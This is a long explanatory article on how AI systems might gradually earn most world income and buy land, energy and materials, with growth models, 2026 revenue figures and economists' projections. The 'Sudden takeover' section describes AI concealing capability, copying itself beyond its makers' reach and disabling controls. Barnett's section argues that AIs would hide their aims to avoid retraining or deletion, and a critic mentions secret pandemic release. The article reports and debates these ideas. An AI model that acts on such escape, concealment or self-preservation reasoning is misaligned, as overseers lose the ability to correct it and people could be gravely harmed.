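# How AI Systems Could Gain Most of the World's Income and Buy Its Raw Materials Step by Step

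## What it would mean for AI systems to earn, own and buy

The gradual path is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over more and more paid work, earn a rising share of the world's income, and use it to buy energy, land and raw materials. This would happen over years through ordinary markets, without any single act of seizure. Economists and AI-safety researchers have written about versions of this scenario since the 1990s, and they disagree sharply about how people would fare.

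A company that used to pay people to keep its books, write its code or settle its insurance claims might pay for an AI system instead. If the payments exceeded what the system costs to run, the surplus could buy more computer chips, more data centres and, in time, robots, which would do more paid work and bring in more money. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay on national economies, describes a loop in which more output leads to more labour, which leads to more output. Money could not expand the skilled workforce quickly before, because a skilled adult takes about twenty years to raise and train. The essay also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. As the loop grew, whoever ran the machines would need more electricity, building sites and copper, and would have to outbid farmers, households and other factories for them.

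The five biggest hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, spent roughly $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, a newsletter summary of an economics paper. The paper's estimates for 2026 and 2027 are $755 billion and $1.09 trillion. Production of AI chips doubles about once a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. But the buyers are companies with human shareholders, so none of this is evidence that AI systems own anything.

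### Earning, owning and directing

Vinding points out in *Thoughts on AI pause* that "in power" and "dominated by" AI can each mean many different things. Likewise, the claim that AI will have most of the income conflates three separate things. An imaginary firm can illustrate all three.

Suppose a firm owns a data centre and sells the work of its AI systems for $100 million a year. It pays $15 million in wages, $25 million for electricity and $10 million to the owner of the site. The remaining $50 million, earned by the chips and software, is called attributed income, meaning income that AI systems produce, whoever receives it. The figure depends on a convention, since the chips would earn nothing without electricity. Economists usually credit each input with its marginal product, the amount by which output would fall if one unit of that input were removed.

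None of the $50 million belongs to an AI system, because the shareholders own the chips, the software and the profit. The firm's AI systems therefore have no owned income, which is income that an AI system can itself keep and spend, in law or in practice. If the firm let one of them keep one per cent of the fees in an electronic wallet to which no person had the key, that system would have owned income. It could spend $1 million a year, whatever a court might decide about whose money it was.

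Now suppose the shareholders hand pricing, purchasing and investment to an AI system. It picks the power supplier, and decides whether the $50 million goes out as dividends or into a second data centre, and where to build. The shareholders still own everything and can, on paper, switch the system off. Owned income has not changed, but an AI system now directs the whole $100 million. In a talk in October, the economist Korinek (2018) contrasted property rights with "who determines de-facto resource allocation". This kind of control may become more common. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) argues that companies will have to adopt AI managers or lose out to those that do, and reports that one company had already named an AI as its chief executive. An AI system can also direct a firm to different degrees. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026) describes a progression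 from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor, and a firm could stop at any of these.

AI systems could produce nine-tenths of world income while owning none of it and having no say in how people spend it. Freeman (2018) uses "earn more of the income" in this sense when he discusses robots in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, and his concern is which people own the robots. Conversely, an AI system could be legally free and keep its own wages, yet have nothing left after paying for power and repairs. Korinek (2018) calls such machines "emancipated but broke" in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*.

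In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson lists possible legal statuses for cheap robots: undocumented illegals, legal slaves, free minds renting their bodies, or free minds in debt and liable to repossession. He argues that his conclusions about wages and growth hardly depend on which of these is most common. That seems right for wages, since a cheap worker undercuts an expensive one no matter who receives the pay. It is less clearly right for who ends up owning the land and the power stations, because a free machine can save what it earns beyond its upkeep, while an owned machine's surplus goes to its owner.

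### Sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems seize control of the world in a short time, by force, deception or sabotage. Typically, a system becomes far more capable than its makers realise, conceals this, copies itself beyond their reach and then disables whatever could stop it, including rival AI systems. Hanson's 2008 essay mentions an extreme form, in which a single machine makes a whole series of inventions unnoticed within a week and then takes over the world. He thought this unlikely any time soon. According to 80,000 Hours, few people now find an overnight leap in ability plausible, but it still considers a leap over some months a real possibility.

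The two paths differ in speed and, probably more importantly, in means. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, separates gains that AI systems make inside the system of property rights from those they make outside it. Inside, they could accumulate resources because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside, they could use brute force or superior intelligence to extract income from people. His example is the computer virus, which absorbs resources that nobody sold to it.

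The paths can also combine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik cites an argument by the writer J. Storrs Hall that an AI trying to improve itself into a world power alone would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people. Hall argues that it would do much better to specialise, sell its services and get rich the way people do. Tomasik finds this convincing, but adds that becoming a product many people install is also a good way for an AI to spread before it tries something worse.

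Staying within the law also does not settle whether the gradual path is harmless. One writer objected far more to sudden, unlawful seizure than to gradual gains through legal rights and voluntary trade. In reply, an online commenter, loic, asked about AI systems that buy farmland and put it to other uses until large numbers of people cannot provide for themselves.

### Labour share, rent and subsistence

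The labour share is the part of total income that people receive for their work. Korinek told the podcast Clearer Thinking that about two-thirds of output goes to labour today, and he expects AI to shrink that fraction if it succeeds in replacing workers. Workers can get richer even as the labour share falls. If a country's income rises from 100 to 300 while its wage bill rises from 66 to 90, the labour share drops from 66 to 30 per cent, but workers are over a third better off. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, include this case among the possible outcomes, along with falling wages and wages that grow faster than output.

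A fixed factor is an input that nobody can make more of at will, such as land, sunlight or ore in the ground. How fixed it is depends partly on the time horizon. Korinek counts energy as an example, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth is limited, but people can keep building power stations for a long time before they reach that limit. Rent is the income that goes to whoever owns a fixed factor. Suppose farmers in a valley of 1,000 hectares pay $300 a year for each hectare, and a data-centre builder offers $3,000. The supply of land in the valley can't grow in response, so the rent rises tenfold. A farmer who owns the land becomes much richer, while a tenant has to leave. If the same thing happens in enough valleys, everyone pays more for food. Much of the disagreement about the gradual path is about how many people would be in the landowner's position and how many in the tenant's.

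Subsistence is the minimum a person or machine needs to keep going and be replaced. For a person, that means food, shelter and the cost of raising children. For an AI system, it means electricity, cooling and new chips when the old ones wear out. If an AI system can do a day's bookkeeping for $2 of power and wear, competition pulls the price of that work towards $2, which is too little for a human bookkeeper to live on.

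People in that position would need some income other than wages. Bryan Caplan, restating Hanson's view on Econlib, describes machines that earn only enough to subsist while people live well above subsistence because they own land, capital and many robots. His reasoning covers only people who own such things.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might replace workers outright is about two centuries old; Hanson traces it to David Ricardo in 1821. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper by Hanson whose latest references date from 1998, put the idea into a growth model in which computers take over one kind of job after another, so that wages rise for a long time and eventually fall. The model has no special date on which machine intelligence arrives. Hanson also saw that whoever pays for a new machine must recover the money from its wages, whether they own the machine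 or it is autonomous and repays a debt. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, *Human legacies when robots rule the earth*, he observed that computers had improved exponentially but had displaced jobs at a modest, roughly constant rate. On this view, a world dominated by robots could develop slowly out of a human one, perhaps over centuries.

The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano brought the question of control into the discussion. He had argued in May 2014, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, that AI could make inequality last. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, he wrote, but the distribution shortly after human-level AI might matter for a very long time. That August, his blog post *Three impacts of machine intelligence* sorted the consequences of human-level AI into three categories.

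Christiano predicted that economic growth would become ten or more times faster until resources run short, partly because robots can build robots much faster than people can raise children. He also expected wages to fall, probably very far, and called this the most robust of his predictions. People could stay rich in absolute terms, but mainly because they would own some of the machines. His last and most speculative prediction was that human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future.

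Christiano gave the example of PepsiCo, a group of people whom the law binds to serve other people. Because of that tie, it would be surprising today to find the company controlling 30 per cent of the world's resources and pursuing a mission that interests no human being. If AI systems ran such firms, the tie could loosen. Christiano doubted that people would keep making the real decisions with the help of ever better assistants, since a minority of seven billion humans would have to manage the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers. He also guessed that most people would not do much to stop the loss of human control, and that machines could make a plausible case for equal moral standing.

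In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano rated the change in values as less likely than the other two impacts, probably bad, easier to prevent by coordination, and more important in the long run. He expected none of the three to come in a sudden jump. One commenter found ever faster growth hard to reconcile with low interest rates on 30-year government bonds, since investors who expected a boom would demand much higher rates. Another commenter, who had bet against 30-year US debt, replied that investors thought such a boom unlikely. Their exchange bears on how soon these changes might happen but does not affect the argument about control.

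In talks in 2018, the economist Korinek described people and machines in the same terms, as entities that absorb resources, supply work and multiply at a rate that depends on what they absorb. Textbook economics instead treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. In Korinek's framework, a data centre's spending on power is consumption, and an economy in which machines produce only for machines can function. He rejected as a fallacy the common reassurance that the economy will still need humans to provide demand. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an account of his framework, includes artificially enhanced humans among the entities that could command a growing share of scarce resources.

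Korinek thought the process might already be under way, and pointed to labour's falling share of income, expensive land in Silicon Valley, and technology companies that accumulate wealth that shareholders have little say over. These facts fit his account, but they could also have other explanations, such as weak competition and strict limits on building. Economists have since taken up the subject. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, covers how AI agents that work for long stretches with little human oversight might shape markets, and which institutions those markets would need.

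### Five views of where it leads

People who take the gradual path seriously, or who reject it, hold roughly five positions.

- AI systems can earn and own a great deal under the same laws as everyone else, and people end up better off for trading with them.
- AI systems, or whoever runs them, can bid up land, energy and materials until many people cannot afford to live, even though nobody breaks a law.
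- People keep legal title to the assets and lose control of them anyway, because AI systems make the decisions.
- AI systems strong enough to buy most of the world would find it easier to seize it, so a sudden takeover would come first.
- The income stays with the people who own the machines, which makes the real contest one between owners and everyone else, as in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*.

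## How a small share of world income becomes a large one

All five views concern a world in which AI systems earn a large share of world income. In late 2026 they earn something like a thousandth of it. How long the change would take depends mostly on how much faster AI income grows than other income.

### The arithmetic of the share

Let s be AI's share of world income, counting attributed income, so that it does not matter who receives the money. Everyone else has 1 − s, and the ratio of AI income to all other income is s/(1 − s). At a share of 10 per cent the ratio is 10 to 90, or one ninth. At 50 per cent it is one. The ratio follows a simple rule:

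growth rate of s/(1 − s) = growth rate of AI income − growth rate of all other income

If AI income grows by 20 per cent a year and other income by 3 per cent, the ratio of AI income to other income grows by about 17 per cent a year and doubles roughly every four and a half years. This is only arithmetic, so it is no reason to expect the gap between the two growth rates to last.

If the AI share of world income is 0.1 per cent at the end of 2026, the ratio of AI income to all other income is about one to a thousand. Ten doublings multiply that ratio by 1,024 and bring the AI share to just over half.

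| Doublings of the ratio | AI's share of income | Year, if the ratio doubles every year | Year, if it doubles every four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 2026 | 2026 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2030 | 2042 |
| 7 | 11% | 2033 | 2054 |
| 8 | 20% | 2034 | 2058 |
| 9 | 34% | 2035 | 2062 |
| 10 | 51% | 2036 | 2066 |
| 13 | 89% | 2039 | 2078 |

The share would be easy to overlook for most of that time. With a doubling every year, it gains a tenth of a percentage point in the first year and almost 17 points in the tenth. Going from 10 to 50 per cent takes a little over three doublings. An error in the starting figure matters much less than an error in the growth rates. If the true share today were 0.2 per cent, every date in the table would come one doubling earlier.

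A doubling every year is a very demanding assumption, though. If other income kept growing at 3 per cent, AI income would have to grow by about 106 per cent every year, and by the tenth year world output would be growing at 38 per cent. If world output grew at only 3 per cent, everyone else's income would have to fall by nearly a quarter in the tenth year. A doubling every four years is less demanding, but in the last year before AI's share reaches half, it still requires either world growth of about 12 per cent or, if world output grows at 3 per cent, a 5 per cent drop in everyone else's income.

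### The starting point in late 2026

The 0.1 per cent comes from the sales of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports figures that Anthropic disclosed ahead of its planned stock-market listing. Its run rate, which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, was about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 and $81 billion a month later. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion in early October. Together they make $131 billion, or 0.11 per cent of world output of very roughly $120 trillion a year.

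The OpenAI figure is the less certain of the two. Nine days earlier, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put it at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also relies on an unnamed source for its third-quarter figure. Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the same quarter, though the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Four times the combined quarterly revenue is $108 billion, or 0.09 per cent of world output, so the starting share is about a thousandth either way.

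Revenue is an imperfect stand-in for attributed income. It is too high in that it includes money the companies pass on to staff and power suppliers, but it also leaves out the AI work of Google, Microsoft, the Chinese developers and every firm that runs its own models. Revenue also isn't profit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. None of the revenue is owned income, since customers pay companies, not AI systems.

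Current growth is faster than in either column of the table. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in a year, a pace that would double the ratio about every eight months. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140 per cent in the second quarter and by about 47 per cent in the third. Even the slower rate would more than quadruple sales in a year. But companies this young often grow very fast for a while, and Anthropic's slowdown shows that a few quarters are a poor guide to the next ten years.

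### Machines that replace workers

Growth at such rates could last only if machines stopped depending on people. A second excavator is of little use without a second driver. Firms can turn this year's output into more excavators but not more drivers, so workers remain the scarce input. Trammell and Korinek attribute the steady growth of rich countries, about 2 per cent a year, to technology that makes each worker more productive. On their account, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth in this way once machines could do the driving too.

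In the 2001 version of Hanson's model, the price of computers determines when they shift from complementing workers to replacing them, and so when wages stop rising and start to fall. While computers are expensive, firms use them only for the few jobs at which they are far better than people, and the computers complement workers in the other jobs. As computers get cheaper, firms also use them for jobs at which their advantage is slight, until computers replace workers altogether. Growth then jumps, because computers improve faster than technology in general and now do the work that used to hold the economy back. The number of machine workers grows very quickly, and each consumes less and less.

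Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, report Hanson's figures of 4.3 per cent growth a year before machine intelligence and about 40 per cent afterwards. The second figure depends heavily on how fast he assumed computing capacity would improve, since the two rates are close.

This can happen even if machines do not become much cheaper. Trammell and Korinek build a variant of Hanson's model in which a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount. At first nobody builds one, because hiring people is cheaper. But wages rise as the economy accumulates equipment, so building the robot eventually becomes profitable, however high its fixed cost.

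The speed of growth after that point follows a rule that Latham-Proença (2026) sets out in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note from the funder Coefficient Giving:

growth rate = investment rate × yearly output per unit of machine capital − depreciation

Suppose machines worth $100 produce $50 of output a year. If their owners invest 40 per cent of that output, they add $20 of new machines, and if 5 per cent of the old machines wear out, they lose $5. The stock grows from $100 to $115, or 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 15 per cent a year, and doubles in about five years. In today's economy the same investment would run into diminishing returns, because there would be nobody to run the extra machines.

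Nobody has a good estimate of the middle term, the output of a capital stock made up of robots, data centres, power systems, mines and the machinery to reproduce them. Latham-Proença says he has no credible figure. He borrows a growth rate of 18 per cent from simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, who assumed that each dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year, that 10 per cent of machines wear out each year, and that people are patient enough to invest 56 per cent of output. With an investment rate of 25 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent, each dollar of machines would have to produce 92 cents a year to give the same growth.

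If machine income grew by 18 per cent a year and all other income by 2 per cent, the ratio in the share formula would double in a little under five years. In this kind of model, the machine share would therefore rise somewhat more slowly than in the right-hand column of the table, even with full automation from the start.

### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek treat machines replacing workers and machines getting better at building machines as separate events with different effects on who earns what. If machines can fully replace people in production, total output is what machines make plus what workers make. Suppose people produce 60 and machines 40, and machine output doubles every five years while human output stays the same. After twenty years machines produce 640 out of 700, and the labour share has fallen from 60 to under 9 per cent, though no worker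 is poorer. If machines also get better at building machines, growth speeds up, and the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

Wages can fall in a slightly more detailed version of the model, in which workers also need equipment. When robots become more productive, investors move money from workers' tools into robots, and each worker produces less. Trammell and Korinek don't think theory settles whether wages rise or fall overall. They give the example of horses, which lost most of their work to engines, though total spending on horses has since gone up and down without trending toward zero.

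Research is different because new ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how quickly this happens across the US economy, and find that automating research alone could not sustain growth if the population stayed constant. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, automating research would raise long-run technology growth only from a third of a per cent to half a per cent a year. Production would still need people, so there would be no reason for the labour share to collapse.

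But the temporary surge could be very large. If software became as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips installed by early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and installed computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. Returns to research vary widely by field, and in semiconductors and AI software they have been high enough that automated research could speed itself up without limit if nothing else got in the way. Trammell and Korinek list several possible obstacles: experiments that have to run one after another, a need for data from the real economy, and firms that stop investing in inventions because a rival's invention will soon replace them.

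For the gradual path, then, automated production raises AI's share directly, while automated research matters mostly because it could bring automated production sooner.

### Whether wages collapse

The second of the two growth rates in the share formula depends largely on wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they would measure by the computation a machine needs to do each one. At any time, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises steadily. Economic output requires all the tasks, and doing more of one can't make up for neglecting another.

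In this model, early automation raises wages. People leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest, where more people now work on each task and have plenty of cheap machine work to complement their own. Later, there are too many people for the remaining tasks. Some of them do work that a machine could do equally well, and competition lowers the wage to the cost of the machine. This can happen while some tasks still need a person.

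Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If machines pile up faster than new tasks become automatable, workers stay scarce and their pay rises. If automation outruns the supply of machines, pay falls. In the long run the result depends on the most complex tasks:

- If the tasks that people can do have an upper limit of complexity, machines reach it in finite time, and wages collapse no matter how much people save.
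- If there is no limit, and enough of the work lies far up the scale, wages may rise for ever.
- If there is no limit but hardly any work lies far up the scale, wages eventually collapse as well.

In simulations where machines reach the limit in 20 years or in 5, growth is about ten times faster than under business as usual, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large block of office work and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, but recover once the stock of machines has caught up.

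The argument for a limit is that the human brain performs a finite amount of computation. The usual objection is that technology keeps creating new jobs, but Korinek and Suh answer that a new job is only a new mixture of old tasks. Their example is writing instructions for AI systems, which involves defining a goal, drafting text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. This answer is fairly convincing about what machines will be able to do, but less so about what people will let them do. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything, if society kept enough work for humans, such as that of priests and judges.

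The size of the final fall is also uncertain. Trammell and Korinek point out that economists can't directly observe how productive labour and capital each are, so different versions of the model fit the same historical data but end with different wages. They regard the early rise in wages as the more robust result.

### Current projections

The fastest recent estimate is from Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast such an economy could grow if robots did all the work and its owners reinvested what it produced. He estimated that physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Robots and chips are a small part of the total, and making them ten times as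 expensive hardly changes the result. If half of the output went to consumption, output would double in 20 months.

Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and run the robots, which he says current systems are not close to doing. He assumes no other new technology, which makes the estimate cautious in one respect. The yearly doubling applies once a machine economy exists. He expects the first doubling from today's factories to take several years for total production and about four years for electricity generation.

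His figures also measure physical output, not income. He avoids converting them to GDP because prices would change too much. If the quantity of machine-made goods doubled while their price halved, the income from selling them would not grow. A yearly doubling of output therefore doesn't justify using the yearly column of the table above.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute in September, makes more conventional projections. It models the US economy to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions and does not assign probabilities to them.

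| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% at the start) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

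In the extreme case, output is a third higher than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is almost the same, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages for the rest of the workforce are 34 per cent higher than they would have been without AI, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and so workers such as electricians and carers become scarce. The model also has only one kind of capital, so it can't show how much of the extra income would come from AI hardware and how much from offices and lorries.

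The extreme case seems far from current conditions. Korinek and colleagues estimate that about 1.4 per cent of tasks were done with AI in mid-2026, and this case would require that share to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. The median answers in their survey of 10,980 American adults gave a result close to the substantial scenario.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace them and copy themselves. Across many runs of the model for 2025 to 2045, each with different assumptions, growth with agents was faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and by 2.6 points in the median run. Different parts of the report give the economy with agents in 2045 as three, 3.6 and nearly four times the size of the other one.

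These multiples depend on a minority of runs with explosive growth. An extra 2.6 percentage points a year for twenty years would make an economy only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2 per cent of the runs, the economy with assistants grew faster than the one with agents, because agents were inefficient and chips were scarce. Sytsma assumes that developers solve the safety problems of autonomous AI and that the transition costs nothing, so he treats his results as an upper bound.

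Several of these estimates come from a small, connected group using similar models, so they are less independent than they look. Korinek is an author of three of the papers above. Coefficient Giving employs Binder and published Latham-Proença's note. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it supported Erdil and Besiroglu's paper and helped fund the RAND programme. These connections don't make the estimates wrong.

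### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

The strongest reason to doubt that AI's share of world income will rise smoothly to half is that abundance lowers prices. Farm output has risen enormously over two centuries, while farming's share of income in rich countries has fallen to a few per cent. AI work could follow the same course. In Korinek and colleagues' model, tasks complement each other strongly enough that spending on a task varies with the square root of its relative cost. If AI cuts the cost of drafting contracts by three-quarters, the share of income spent on drafting them falls by half. That income goes instead to whatever is still scarce, which may be human work.

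Erdil and Besiroglu discuss this as Baumol effects, after the economist who noticed that live services grow more expensive as manufacturing improves. An economy could automate nearly everything and still grow modestly, because a few essential activities would hold it back. Erdil and Besiroglu list this among nine objections to explosive growth and conclude that none is decisive.

Binder answers this objection by arguing that workers freed by automation could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone who used to do the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. By then, he expects, machines would be able to do the last task too. This argument works better for output than for income. As production approached that limit, the people doing the last task would become the scarcest input, their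 pay would climb, and AI's share would stop rising or fall. To avoid this, the last tasks would have to be automated before the machines accumulated, which is the race Korinek and Suh describe.

Natural resources seem to limit growth less. Trammell and Korinek estimate that resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, a share that is not rising appreciably, and note that humanity uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If the resource share stayed at 5 per cent, full automation would raise long-run growth more than tenfold despite the fixed supply of land. If nothing could substitute for resources, growth would eventually stop and their owners would receive nearly all the income. Binder expects a serious shortage only of oil, and says that without burning fossil fuels the economy would take closer to two years than one to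 double.

Adoption may slow the takeoff more than geology does. Korinek and colleagues cite US Census Bureau surveys in which 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025, mostly for a few tasks and only some of the time. Latham-Proença allows 15 years for the takeoff in rich countries. He expects software and AI research to change within a few years, and power, factories, logistics and regulation to take roughly another decade.

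The lag would be longer in poorer countries, which matters for a share of world income. A machine saves money only where it costs less than the local worker, and in these countries wages are lower and finance, electricity and engineers are harder to get. Latham-Proença assumes a delay of ten years. That is consistent with machines costing about ten times as much relative to labour as in rich countries, if machine costs halve every three years. He also varies how much of the remaining human work machines eventually take over. If they take over all of it, growth reaches 18 per cent. If they take over three-quarters, it reaches 12.1 per cent, and if half, 7.7 per cent.

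Governments could also hold automation back. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but think that stopping growth this way would generally need lasting worldwide cooperation. Binder makes the same point about neighbouring American states, since the one that allowed the robots would collect the profits. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They warn against putting much confidence in this estimate, because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

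## The view that AI systems can grow rich within the law and leave people better off

If machines came to earn most of the world's income, people would not necessarily be poorer. Hanson and the researcher Matthew Barnett both argue that AI systems could earn, save and buy under the same laws as everyone else, and that people could benefit greatly. Barnett has a financial interest, since he co-founded Mechanize, a company that works to speed up automation. In response to criticism about this, he pointed out that he had publicly doubted arguments about AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company.

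### A country to retire to

In 2009 Hanson argued that people should think about which robots to live with as they would think about which country to move to. Someone who had to move abroad would want friends nearby, work that pays, cheap goods and little crime. They would not look for a nation of sickly people or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thought that both his law and economics students and a group of experts had missed this point. When he asked the students what kind of robots they would like to have around, most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop around the same time accepted powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values.

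Hanson argued that while robots are roughly as capable as people, people should want them, like immigrants, to work well and keep the law. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell and will be more like retirees choosing a country to live in, who care far more about whether the locals will leave their savings alone than about whether the locals would hire them. If robots settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expected people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in the new world. This assumes that robots would gain more from keeping the law than from taking what people own, which other writers dispute.

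Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that valued science but was indifferent to human existence. Hanson answered that differences in values mostly matter to people who fear strangers, and that trade, contracts and treaties already let strangers live in peace. He took war, theft and being outbid by richer people more seriously, but thought none of them depended much on whether the other side shared one's values. He advised having people and machines live together under the same institutions, so that many alliances would include both.

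Hanson does let values matter in one place, where he grants that people may dislike immigrants who crowd their favourite hiking trails, but he calls this effect weak. That is fair for immigrants, who arrive with ordinary incomes, but the effect would be much stronger if the newcomers had 99 per cent of the money.

### Why an AI system might want a job

Hanson's argument is about what people should want from machines. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, adds a reason why machines might go along with it. He expects AI agents to plan and act on their own within about a decade, some of them with aims that people do not share. At first they would be too weak to take over the world, and people could alter them or switch them off at any time. Their best chance of getting what they want would be some independence. They might try to copy themselves out of the data centre or ask for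 the right to own property, sign contracts and bring legal claims.

Barnett thinks people should consider agreeing to such requests. He imagines an AI system of about human ability that wants only paperclips. Without rights, it has to hide this aim, because its owners would retrain or delete it if they knew. If it had rights, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. Theft or fraud might get it switched off, and then it would get no more paperclips. If an AI system turned out to want what people want, it could donate its pay to them, so people would lose little from the policy.

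In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a critic compared the proposal to giving burglars money so they don't have to break in. The critic argued that an AI system that wants paperclips could get more of them by owning property, but might get more still by also secretly releasing a pandemic, since machines don't fall ill. Whatever the law forbids, some AI systems would gain by secretly breaking it. Barnett replied that people have conflicting aims too, and that wars and crimes come mostly from bad incentives and failed bargains. He thinks well-designed laws could make honest trade the better choice for the great majority of possible agents. The critic countered that people seldom plot against each other because nearly all of them badly want to fit in, and that there is no reason to expect the same desire in AI systems.

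Barnett's example is most convincing for the case he describes, an AI system that the police could plausibly catch. It gives little reason to expect the same restraint from much stronger systems.

### A smaller share of a much larger economy

Neither argument would help people much if a shrinking share of income made them poor. But just as workers can get richer while the labour share falls, people as a whole can get richer while their share falls, if total income grows fast enough:

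people's income = people's share of income × total income

Nearly all of the world's income goes to people today. If the economy grows a thousandfold and people's share falls to 1 per cent, they receive 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 times today's total income. With the same population, the average person's income is about ten times what it is now. People's share could fall to about 0.1 per cent before the average income returned to today's level.

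The economy would take about 42 years to grow a thousandfold at 18 per cent a year, the rate Latham-Proença borrowed for full automation, and about 234 years at 3 per cent. In the faster case people's income would rise by 5.7 per cent a year even as their share collapsed. But if the economy only tripled while people's share fell to 20 per cent, their income would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times its original level, leaving them 40 per cent poorer. The optimistic view therefore holds only if growth is very fast or people's share falls slowly.

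History partly supports this view. Nearly all Americans worked on farms in the late eighteenth century, and machines have since taken over most of that work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* reports that real income per worker is now about 25 times what it was then, and that labour still receives about two-thirds of income. So machines can take over most existing jobs and leave workers richer. But those workers moved to jobs that machines could not do, so this history does not show that people can grow richer while their share of income collapses.

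Wages might rise even if machines could do every job. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* bases this claim on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, and people could likewise earn more by trading with machines. The essay also acknowledges that wages could fall to zero.

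Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to fall, possibly below subsistence, but most people to become far better off because they also earn money from investments. Hanson made a similar argument in 2010, that because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence, modest savings today could support many descendants if property stays secure.

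Suppose savings earn 18 per cent a year and the economy grows at the same rate. A retiree with $100,000 spends 5 per cent of her wealth each year and leaves the rest invested. After twenty years she has about $1.15 million and can spend about $58,000 a year instead of $5,000. The economy has grown 27-fold, so although she is much richer, her share of the world's wealth has fallen by more than half. But $5,000 is not enough to live on in a rich country, so she would need wages or other income until her savings had grown.

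She would also need access to the investments that pay so well. This came up in the discussion beneath Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), after Barnett suggested that people could live off their assets like retirees. A commenter, Ian Turner, objected that AI systems would probably manage capital better than people, and would eventually own all of it. Barnett did not answer the objection.

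The objection is right about shares of wealth, but a falling share does not by itself make people poor. If AI systems earned 20 per cent on their capital and people earned 15 per cent, the ratio of human to machine wealth would halve every 16 years, while human wealth doubled every five. People could also earn the machines' return by owning shares in firms that machines run, but those shares are not always for sale to the public. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that American workers cannot put their pension savings directly into the AI company xAI, though the sultan of Oman can invest in it. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, if it goes ahead, would let the public buy shares in one AI company.

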